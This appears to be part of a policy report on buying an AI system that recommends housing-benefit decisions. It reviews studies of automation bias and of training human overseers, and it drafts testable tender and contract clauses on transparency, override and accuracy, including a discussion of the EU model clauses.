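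*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which half of 50 physicians had access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may not have asked the model a question that would have produced it. The trial used written cases, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it could replace a doctor who has to examine the patient.

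More recent trials are somewhat more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether physicians received it as a first or a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

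This pattern extends beyond medicine. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy on decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person, but to improve it when the person was better. A buyer should therefore compare at least three results on the same files: caseworkers alone, the system alone, and caseworkers with the system.

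### Experts doing their own work

Many of these experiments asked people to do unfamiliar tasks with nothing at stake. In their 2025 survey, Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, for example to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept a recommendation to save time. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it with such experts found much weaker evidence. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest a lack of motivation caused much of the bias in the other studies.

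Evidence from real consultations supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received the output of a chatbot that had prepared the consultation. Software did little better than chance at telling their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, which is good evidence against wholesale copying. The test doesn't show how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes, because it didn't check the notes against the right answers.

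Experts can over-rely on AI too, as the radiologists in Dratsch's study did when they followed wrong suggestions while reading mammograms. Many of the studies that found strong bias also involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check than facts in a file, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested the experts their systems were intended for.

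The city's caseworkers fall somewhere in between. They know benefit law and understand what a wrong refusal does to a tenant. But if their office rewards them for closing files quickly, they have the same incentive as a crowd worker, and their expertise may not help much.

### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

The more accurate a system is, the larger the share of its errors reviewers must correct to improve on it. If caseworkers still reject 3% of right outputs, they must correct more than 57% of the errors of a 95% accurate system, compared with 27% at 90%. Above about 97% accuracy, review would lower accuracy even if they corrected every error, because they would reject more right outputs than there are wrong ones. Review could then improve accuracy only if they rejected fewer right outputs.

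Finding each error also takes more work as a system becomes more accurate. At 12 minutes per check, a caseworker reviewing a 90% accurate system will find an error every two hours on average. With a 99% accurate system, it takes 20 hours, or more than three working days at six hours of checking a day. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a reviewer who makes an effort only when the machine is likely enough to be wrong to make it worthwhile. As the machine improves, she delegates more decisions to it, including some that it gets wrong. The combined accuracy of reviewer and machine can therefore fall before rising again as the machine approaches perfection.

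Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. They worked either without AI or with a system they knew to be 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system, followed the advice more often and judged the applicants less accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only when the score took the recruiters' confidence into account, not when it simply counted right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect system did best. The recruiters were doing paid work on their usual platform, but Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international skills survey. The experiment gives buyers reason to plan for users paying less attention as a system improves, though it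 hardly justifies choosing a less accurate system.

Improvements may also first remove the errors that are easiest to catch. Suppose a system makes 40 errors a day, half of them typing errors and half misapplied rules, and caseworkers catch them at the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They catch about 23 and miss 17. If an update removes all the typing errors, caseworkers catch about six of the remaining 20 and miss 14. The update halves the system's errors, but the number that reach applicants falls by less than a fifth.

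Finally, reviewers need knowledge that the system lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier research in which people had successfully checked a language model's answers. They found that these people's own knowledge probably contributed to their success, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve. Caseworkers will probably keep an advantage longest on facts that never reach the file, such as what a tenant said on the phone.

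### Which remedies work, and what they cost

The table compares seven remedies for the city, whose eight caseworkers have a combined 48 hours a day for 400 applications. Almost all of the evidence comes from laboratories, online experiments or written test cases, so the size of the effects in a working office is uncertain.

| Remedy | Measured or calculated effect | Cost to the city | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
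| Explanations | Mixed, and sometimes more over-reliance | Reading time on every file | Mostly laboratory |
| Confidence displays | 7.6 points higher in one trial, combined with a general accuracy figure | Seconds per file, plus calibration checks | Written test cases only |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Less over-reliance, but not reliably | 20 minutes per file | Mostly laboratory |
| Extra work to overrule the system | Fewer corrections and fewer false rejections, with accuracy about the same | A short form for each override | Online experiment only |
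| Second reviewer | Final accuracy of 91.1% to 91.5%, instead of 91.3% | Up to twice the checking time | Calculation only |
| Accountability and bonuses | No consistent effect from a small bonus | Mainly time to review closed cases | Online experiment only |
| Less time pressure | Mixed | Six more caseworkers to check every file | Mostly laboratory |

**Explanations** help mainly when they make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the output took much less effort than doing the task. This suggests that a link to the conflicting payslip would be more useful than a paragraph about the applicant's "financial profile". Explanations have worked poorly where checking is hard. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less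 accurate and visual explanations did not prevent this. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

Citations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result suggests the city should test whether caseworkers notice when a cited page doesn't support the recommendation.

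Another approach is to have the model argue both sides. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones. A caseworker's growing confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has checked a file well.

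An explanation can also change behaviour without conveying real information. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to decide on parole for fictional candidates. Decisions were slightly fairer when balanced AI recommendations came with charts of the AI's supposed ethnic bias than when they came without charts. The researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the charts probably reminded people to be fair rather than informing them about the system.

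**Confidence displays** improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72 physicians with prior AI training who were given six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both displays, it is unclear which one helped. The trial's error rate of one in two is also higher than most offices would tolerate.

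The traffic light seems the more promising part, because it flags individual cases for a physician to examine. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, participants with a discriminatory system got only a general warning that it discriminated, and they followed its recommendations as often as others followed the fair system's. If the city asks for something similar to the traffic light, it should test how often the light is green when the recommendation is wrong, since several models can make the same mistake.

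**Deciding before seeing the AI's output** reduces over-reliance, according to studies cited in *Trusting the Tool*, and Ziadeh and Knoche also report gains in accuracy. But it doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since CORA's users all answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Everett and colleagues found improvements whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

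It also takes more staff time. The caseworker cannot use the system's findings to shorten her reading, so the city's staff could handle only 144 files a day, the same as without the system. The city could manage it for a sample of perhaps 30 files, which would take ten hours. The sample must include recommended approvals as well as refusals, or caseworkers will know what the system recommended before they open the file.

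**Forced justification** has different effects depending on which decisions staff have to justify. If only overrides need a written reason, disagreeing takes more effort, as it did for the participants who had to enter a corrected figure. This can look harmless because overall accuracy may still rise. In the formula, if a form reduces *c* from 40% to 32% and *u* from 3% to 2%, final accuracy rises from 91.3% to 91.4%, but more of the system's errors reach applicants. If those errors are mostly wrong refusals, the city is worse off despite the higher accuracy. Asking for a reason for every refusal, whether or not the system recommended it, would at least remove the penalty for disagreeing.

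Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and two caseworkers each correct 40% of its errors and wrongly reject 3% of its right outputs, with their mistakes independent. If either can overrule the system, together they correct 64% of errors but reject nearly 6% of right outputs. Final accuracy is 91.1%, slightly below the 91.3% with one reviewer. If both must agree to overrule it, accuracy is 91.5%. Reading the whole file when the two disagree brings a larger gain.

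Their mistakes may not be independent, either. Beck and colleagues warn that when the same AI suggestion has influenced all the reviewers, their agreement can make quality look higher than it is. The second caseworker should therefore not see the recommendation or her colleague's decision. Even with the 12-minute check, reviewing the 120 recommended refusals a second time would take 24 hours, half of the day's checking time.

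**Accountability** affects the strength of automation bias, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but money seems to have little effect. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small, and no bonus can help people who don't understand the rules they are checking. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy, but those with the better system still put in less effort. Accountability to an employer can also work against applicants. In interviews, some of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. A city can provide that guidance at little cost, for example by stating that caseworkers don't need a supervisor's approval to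 reject a recommendation that contradicts a document.

**Reducing time pressure** has had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent and accuracy were almost uncorrelated. After the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and attitudes, people who took longer were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more right ones. Extra time probably helps only if caseworkers use it to open the documents. The city should work out how many files its staff can check properly before it pays for the other remedies.

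## What competence and training do overseers need?

An overseer needs to know the subject and where the system tends to fail, be able to check its outputs, and have the authority and confidence to disagree with it. A supplier can teach staff where its system fails and how to use its checking tools, but the buyer has to find people who already know the subject and give them permission to disagree. Trials show that a short general training course does little to reduce over-reliance and can make people reject good advice.

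### Four kinds of competence

**Knowledge of the subject**, for the housing-benefit caseworkers, means knowing benefit law and which documents prove income and rent. Caseworkers may know less of this than a city assumes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit. The 31 who worked without AI got 49% right. These caseworkers help clients with many different programmes and don't decide applications, so the city's staff should do better on the one benefit they handle. But the questions covered mistakes that government eligibility workers commonly make.

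Knowing the subject only partly protects overseers from following wrong AI suggestions. The other 94 caseworkers saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, some of them wrong. On questions that most people could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Only four questions were that easy, but the drop suggests that many caseworkers abandoned answers they would have got right alone. Years of experience barely predicted accuracy. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong, tutors erred on 66% of questions, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. When the AI added written reasoning without highlighting anything, the two groups did not differ significantly.

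**Knowledge of the system's limits** does not come automatically with use. After 45 questions, the Los Angeles caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers also learn these limits slowly on the job, because few people complain about a wrongly approved application. The supplier therefore has to tell caseworkers where the system fails.

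Skill in checking outputs means knowing which document to open, what to compare it with and when to stop. A city caseworker might know the income rules well but not think to check whether the system read a weekly wage as a monthly one. The supplier can show her how to find the payslip behind a recommendation, but only the city can teach her what it accepts as proof of income.

**Authority and confidence to disagree** depend more on the employer than on any course. Authority comes from rules, such as whether an override needs a supervisor's signature, while confidence is personal. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates with better programming skills and more faith in their own ability were more likely to accept good AI advice and reject misleading advice. This is a correlation, and the confident students may simply have been more able. Gosciak and colleagues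 suspect that caseworkers, similarly, may know the answer but not trust themselves enough to contradict the chatbot. A supplier is a poor choice to teach overseers to disagree, since frequent overrides make its product look bad.

### General AI literacy and training for one system

General AI literacy is what any employee should know about AI, whatever product they use. It helps an office meet the AI Act's broad literacy duty, but a caseworker learns very little from it about the file in front of her. The table compares it with training for the housing-benefit system.

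| Subject | General AI literacy | Training for the housing-benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Models learn patterns from data and produce likely answers | The system reads the documents, extracts income and rent, and applies the benefit rules |
| Typical errors | AI can state false things fluently | It reads some weekly wages as monthly, and misapplies the rule on shared households |
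| Confidence figures | A confident answer may be wrong | Of the last 200 recommendations marked "90%", 150 were right |
| Checking | Compare important claims with a reliable source | Open the payslip and the bank statement, and compare the amounts and dates |
| Disagreeing | People remain responsible for decisions | Choose another outcome and a reason. No supervisor has to approve it if a document contradicts the system |
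| Practice | A quiz | Closed files, some with real errors, with feedback after each one |

The general course might take an hour or two, and most of that should be practice. The caseworker could receive a closed file with the system's recommendation and decide the case as she normally would. She would then see the right answer, the page that proves it, and whether she opened that page. If she missed the error despite opening the page, she probably needs to learn the rule, but if she never opened it, she needs a better checking routine.

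The practice files should include plenty of correct recommendations, so that caseworkers also learn when to accept one. Errors should appear early. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* suggests that people who begin with good experiences of an AI continue to trust its later advice and examine it less. Suppliers' training sessions usually start with an hour of successful examples, which could have the same effect.

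Some medical schools already combine lectures on AI with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

### What trials of training have found

The simplest form of training is a short text to read. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text, taking about four minutes, that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it well. The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Those who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with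 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant.

With only 36 pupils, the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful reduction in over-reliance. Even so, the city would lose more than it gained if its caseworkers changed by the same amounts as the pupils. If its system is right on 360 of 400 applications, they would catch about three more errors a day but reject about 64 more correct recommendations. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance, so the evidence is mixed.

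Telling people to be suspicious has not worked well either. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images while receiving advice that got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

Warnings can succeed when the aim is only to reduce the AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. Briefly warning participants that such models can persuade people and select their facts reduced the change in views by about half. A caseworker has a harder task because she has to reject the system's errors while still following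 it when it is right.

Practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models fail, then practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days afterwards, they and a comparison group worked on six science problems with a chatbot. For half of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. The groups did not differ reliably on good prompts, so the pupils seem to have become more selective without becoming more suspicious in general.

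The study assigned its 116 pupils to groups by whole class, based on the school's timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The study ended after two days, so it is not known whether the pupils would still have asked those questions a month later.

The most relevant trial of professionals shows how much they can still over-rely on AI after a long course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted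 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3% overall, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

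Suppliers could easily misuse this trial, because it doesn't show whether training helped. Everyone in it had taken the 20-hour course, so it shows only that the course did not make physicians immune. The same problem affects a more favorable result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it. The trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours of training. The difference in scores measures the value of access, not of training, and the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues also included only trained physicians, so a better screen can still help after a course.

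None of these trials compared caseworkers who practised on their own system's errors with colleagues who did not. Practice can also fail, as in the experiment reported in The Parliament Magazine, where people still followed poor recommendations after several rounds. The city should treat practice with feedback as the most promising option available and measure its effect on its own staff.

### Loss of skill through use

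People who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. The city's caseworkers would then miss more of the system's errors and struggle to decide applications when it is switched off.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and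 each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

But the study was observational. Every centre got the software, so there was no comparison centre to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. The later patients also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have adenomas more often, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the patients probably differed in other ways. She adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, and that detection was low by US standards throughout.

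Other figures from the study are hard to interpret. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the detection rate with AI as 25.3%, lower than the rate before the centres introduced AI. Either the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else had reduced detection there.

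A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, accepts that loss of skill may be less of a problem there. But it notes that doctors working without the software found more large adenomas than doctors using it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. A benefits office could have a similar problem if caseworkers chased every €5 discrepancy the system flagged and missed a misapplied rule.

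Loss of skill is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be in a benefits office. Guarding against it takes little extra work if the city already has caseworkers decide a sample of 30 files a day before they see the recommendation. Each of the eight caseworkers then makes about four unaided decisions a day, and the city can use the results to check whether their accuracy is falling.

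### Assessing overseers

A certificate of attendance doesn't show whether someone can catch an error, and people judge their own ability poorly. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* reports somewhat better self-awareness, with a correlation of 0.355 between students' over-reliance and their own sense of it, though this leaves almost 90% of the variation unexplained.

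The city should test people on case files instead. Gosciak and colleagues based their questions on official records of errors in real cases and had two quality-control experts confirm each answer. This is a good model, and the city could follow it using its own appeals and audit findings. If two senior caseworkers each spend 20 minutes on each of 60 files, the answer key will take 40 hours of staff time.

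The share of errors in the test is a compromise between realism and checking time. At a realistic rate of one error in ten, a test with 20 errors needs 200 files, or 40 hours of checking per person. Using 60 files cuts this to 12 hours, but one recommendation in three is then wrong, which may make caseworkers unusually watchful. The city should not tell them the share of errors, and should expect them to do somewhat worse in daily work than in the test.

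Each caseworker gets two scores, the share of wrong recommendations she corrects and the share of right ones she rejects. Together they show whether her review improves on the system alone. That improvement is the bare minimum, and the city will want her to correct far more of the wrong refusals than it requires. A single test can't rank colleagues precisely. If a caseworker corrects 14 of 20 errors, her true rate could be from about 50% to 90%. The types of error she misses are more informative, because they show what she should practise next.

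The city should first test caseworkers before the system goes live, and include files without any recommendation. The Polish colonoscopy study would have been easier to interpret with such a baseline, in which the same doctors examined comparable cases. A second test after three months makes sense because the study's results appeared that quickly. After that, the city can repeat the test every year and after any major update, or place two deliberate errors a week in each caseworker's queue, as long as someone stops the resulting decisions from reaching applicants.

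To gauge whether staff feel free to disagree with the system, the city can look at how often supervisors reverse overrides and whether the caseworkers who overrule the system most get worse appraisals. File tests don't measure this.

### What to ask of the supplier

The buyer should settle four things with each bidder before choosing one:

- **Materials:** a list of known failures with real examples from other customers, in a form the city can edit. Slides about AI in general are not enough.
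- **Hours:** how long the training takes for each role, and who delivers it. A 20-hour course for eight caseworkers uses 160 hours, more than three days of the whole office's casework.
- **A practice environment:** a copy of the system that runs on the city's closed files and sends nothing to applicants. The city's trainers must be able to insert errors, and new staff must have access throughout the contract.
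- **Retraining after updates:** practice files that show what changed. If an update alters 35 of 500 old recommendations, those 35 files are the obvious training material, and one caseworker can check them all in seven hours.

A bidder that can't name any typical errors in its system either hasn't looked for them or doesn't want to share them. Even if a bidder does name some, the city should add errors it has found itself to the training, because a supplier may prefer to teach errors it has nearly fixed.

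### Expertise in the buying team

The people who choose the system also need expertise before they write the requirements. Otherwise they may ask suppliers for figures they can't interpret, as one US city department did. The team buying the housing-benefit system needs an experienced caseworker, someone who can interpret test results, a lawyer who knows benefit and data protection law, and an IT specialist who can check what the logs contain. One person may cover two of these roles.

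A buyer's analyst and caseworker would catch different problems in a bid. Suppose a supplier reports that caseworkers in another city agreed with 93% of its system's recommendations. The analyst should ask how many of the system's errors those caseworkers caught, and the buyer's caseworker should ask whether the files included self-employed applicants. A toolkit by Punzi and colleagues turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions for suppliers to ask themselves. A buyer can put the same questions to bidders if it has someone who can judge the answers.

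A small city without an analyst can borrow one from a neighbouring city or a university for the few days when the team writes the tests and compares the results. The analyst should not work for any of the bidders. The city will need the analyst again after it signs the contract, when the first update arrives and somebody has to decide whether the new version is good enough to use.

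## How are these properties written into tenders and contracts?

A buyer can enforce transparency and oversight only if the contract describes them precisely enough for someone to check. Abbasi and colleagues describe how to turn an ethical principle into a requirement on how people work with the system, and then turn that requirement into a procurement clause. Each clause then needs a test, because without one the supplier and the buyer can disagree indefinitely about whether the system complies.

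Abbasi and colleagues sort the requirements into five dimensions. The table applies them to the housing-benefit system.

| Dimension | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | The caseworker sees which facts in the file support a recommendation | Compare the facts on the screen with the documents |
| Human oversight and control | The caseworker can replace any recommendation before it takes effect | Override recommendations on test files and read the resulting letters |
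| User competence and cognitive load | A trained caseworker can check a recommendation properly in 12 minutes | Time caseworkers on ordinary files |
| Accountability and traceability | The city can reconstruct a decision a year later | Have an auditor rebuild ten decisions from the log alone |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | The system does not change without the city's consent | Run the same 500 closed files every few months and compare the results |

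The transparency requirements in a tender should specify what the system must explain, to whom and at what stage. The oversight requirements should specify which decisions a person must confirm, how staff can override or suspend the system, where doubtful cases go and who holds which controls. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if the tender does not specify this, the supplier may deliver controls that nobody can use in practice, for example because the interface is poor or there is too little time.

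### A transparency clause

Many tenders would start with a sentence like "The system shall be transparent and its outputs explainable." Every bidder can agree to that, and no test could show that a bidder had broken it. "The system shall show the caseworker the main reasons for each recommendation" is better, because it names the reader and the moment. But a supplier could satisfy it with "The applicant's financial profile shows inconsistencies." A testable version might read:

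> The system shall show the caseworker the facts in the file that support each recommendation to refuse or investigate, on the same screen as the recommendation. Each fact shall link to the page it comes from. The city will check this on 200 closed files that the supplier has not seen. In at least 190 of them, every link shall open the right page and every figure shall match the document.

The number of files matters as much as the percentage. In a test of 200 files, a system that gets 97% of them right would pass about 19 times out of 20, and one that gets 92% right would pass less than one time in ten. In a test of 20 files with a pass mark of 19, the weaker system would pass about half the time.

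This clause ensures that the stated facts are in the file, but not that they led to the recommendation. The system might display a conflict between two income figures when the applicant's postcode determined the recommendation. The city could therefore add a sentence: "If the city corrects every fact shown as a reason and runs the file again, the recommendation shall change." If it doesn't change, something the screen does not show is influencing the result.

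### An override clause

"The system shall ensure meaningful human oversight" has the same weakness. Abbasi and colleagues' example for a case-handling system, which requires an override and a log of both the recommendation and the final decision, is much easier to check. However, a supplier could meet it with an override form that takes ten minutes to complete. If the system is wrong on 40 of the day's 400 applications, correcting all of them would then take 6.7 hours, more than one caseworker's whole day of casework. The city could write instead:

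> Before any letter or payment goes out, a caseworker shall be able to replace a recommendation with any outcome the benefit rules allow. The software shall not require another person's approval. Eight caseworkers will each override ten recommendations on test files. On average, overriding shall take no more than 15 seconds longer than accepting. All 80 log entries shall show the recommendation, the decision, the caseworker, the time and the reason. All 80 letters shall state the caseworker's decision.

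If each override takes 15 extra seconds, 40 overrides add ten minutes to the office's day. The clause specifies the required result and leaves the design to the supplier. If the city prescribed the button's position and colour, it might exclude a better interface and would still not know whether the override worked.

Both clauses depend on files the supplier has not seen, since a supplier could otherwise adjust its system to pass. According to GAO, the US memorandum M-25-22 similarly directs agencies to keep their test data away from the supplier and make it as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

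### The EU model clauses

Buyers in the European Union can draw on the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which turns most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contract terms. A first version appeared in September 2023. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides the current text, a light version for systems that are not high-risk, and a commentary. Using the clauses is voluntary, and the Commission calls the high-risk text a working document that does not reflect its official position.

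The table shows what the high-risk version fixes and what it leaves to the buyer.

| Subject | Fixed text | Optional or blank |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 2) | The supplier tests before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if asked | The thresholds are blank |
| Documents (Article 4) | The supplier hands over technical documentation and instructions for use at delivery, and updates them at least after every substantial modification | The buyer's right to copy them for internal use is optional |
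| Logs (Article 5) | The system logs events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over | Real-time access for the buyer is optional |
| Transparency (Article 6) | The buyer can interpret the output and use it appropriately | The specific measures, in Annex E, are blank |
| Oversight (Article 7) | Overseers can do everything listed in Article 14 of the AI Act, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it | The specific measures, in Annex F, are optional and blank |
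| Accuracy (Article 8) | The system is "appropriately" accurate | The required levels, in Annex G, are blank |
| Explanations for affected people (Article 14) | None | The whole article is optional, including access to source code |

The city should select at least two of the options. Without real-time access, it has an express right to the logs themselves only when the contract ends, and a caseworker handling an appeal in September can't wait that long. Article 14 obliges the supplier to help the city explain a decision to the applicant. According to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the light version makes this help standard even though it is meant for less risky systems. The same comparison finds no audit article in the light version, so a buyer who chooses it has to add one.

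Some of the fixed text also needs attention. Under Article 2, the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a city that wants a say in how many wrong refusals are tolerable has to set a limit itself. The definition of "intended purpose" refers to Annex B, which covers datasets, but the space for describing the purpose is in Annex A. The city's lawyers should correct the reference, because many of the supplier's duties depend on the intended purpose.

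The model clauses define "delivery" as the moment when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. They contain no terms on acceptance, so the main contract has to state that the city accepts the system only after running its own tests, even if the supplier has declared it ready.

The supplier must also hand over the documents at delivery. By then the city has signed the contract and can no longer use them to compare products. To get them earlier, it has to ask for them in the tender. It could require every bid to include draft instructions for use, accuracy figures by group and a list of known failures. The preferred bidder could then supply the full technical documentation before the city signs. Under Annex C, this includes signed test reports and an assessment of which oversight measures the system needs.

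### Empty annexes and the case for templates

The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" because it leaves everything of substance to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. He made the same complaint about transparency and oversight in the 2023 version, and found that the 2025 update changed little. He expects buyers without expertise to fill the annexes by referring to technical standards, negotiating with the supplier or asking bidders to propose the content, all of which leave the buyer accepting rules that others have written. In his view, the few buyers skilled enough to fill the annexes themselves would hardly need the template. He thinks the greatest danger is that officials will become complacent if they believe that attaching the clauses has solved the problem.

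His criticism is accurate about the text. If a city attached the clauses but left Annexes E, F and G empty, it would have little more than the AI Act's general wording. But for a system that the Act doesn't yet cover, the clauses would make that wording binding from the day of delivery, and the articles on logs, documents and audits work without any annex.

Staff at every agency GAO selected told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and that vetted contract terms would help. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said their standard AI language was out of date. Karathanasis (2025), in *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*, says the EU clauses make guidance clearer and more consistent, but that buyers must still adapt them to each case and put them in a wider contract that covers payment, liability and intellectual property. A common text also saves suppliers from answering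 each city's questions in a new format. For private buyers, IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* recommends treating the clauses as a library from which a company picks what suits its risks.

Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of well-developed options for each annex, which would meet most of his objection if somebody paid for it. The housing-benefit clauses show what an entry could look like. The transparency clause would go into Annex E and the override clause into Annex F. Annex G might require that at least 90% of recommended refusals be correct when tested on the city's own closed files, with a separate figure for self-employed applicants. A neighbouring city with the same benefit rules could reuse nearly all of this. A hospital could reuse the structure but would need different numbers. Sanchez-Graells would also have an independent authority approve AI purchases,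 since he doubts that contracts can substitute for regulation.

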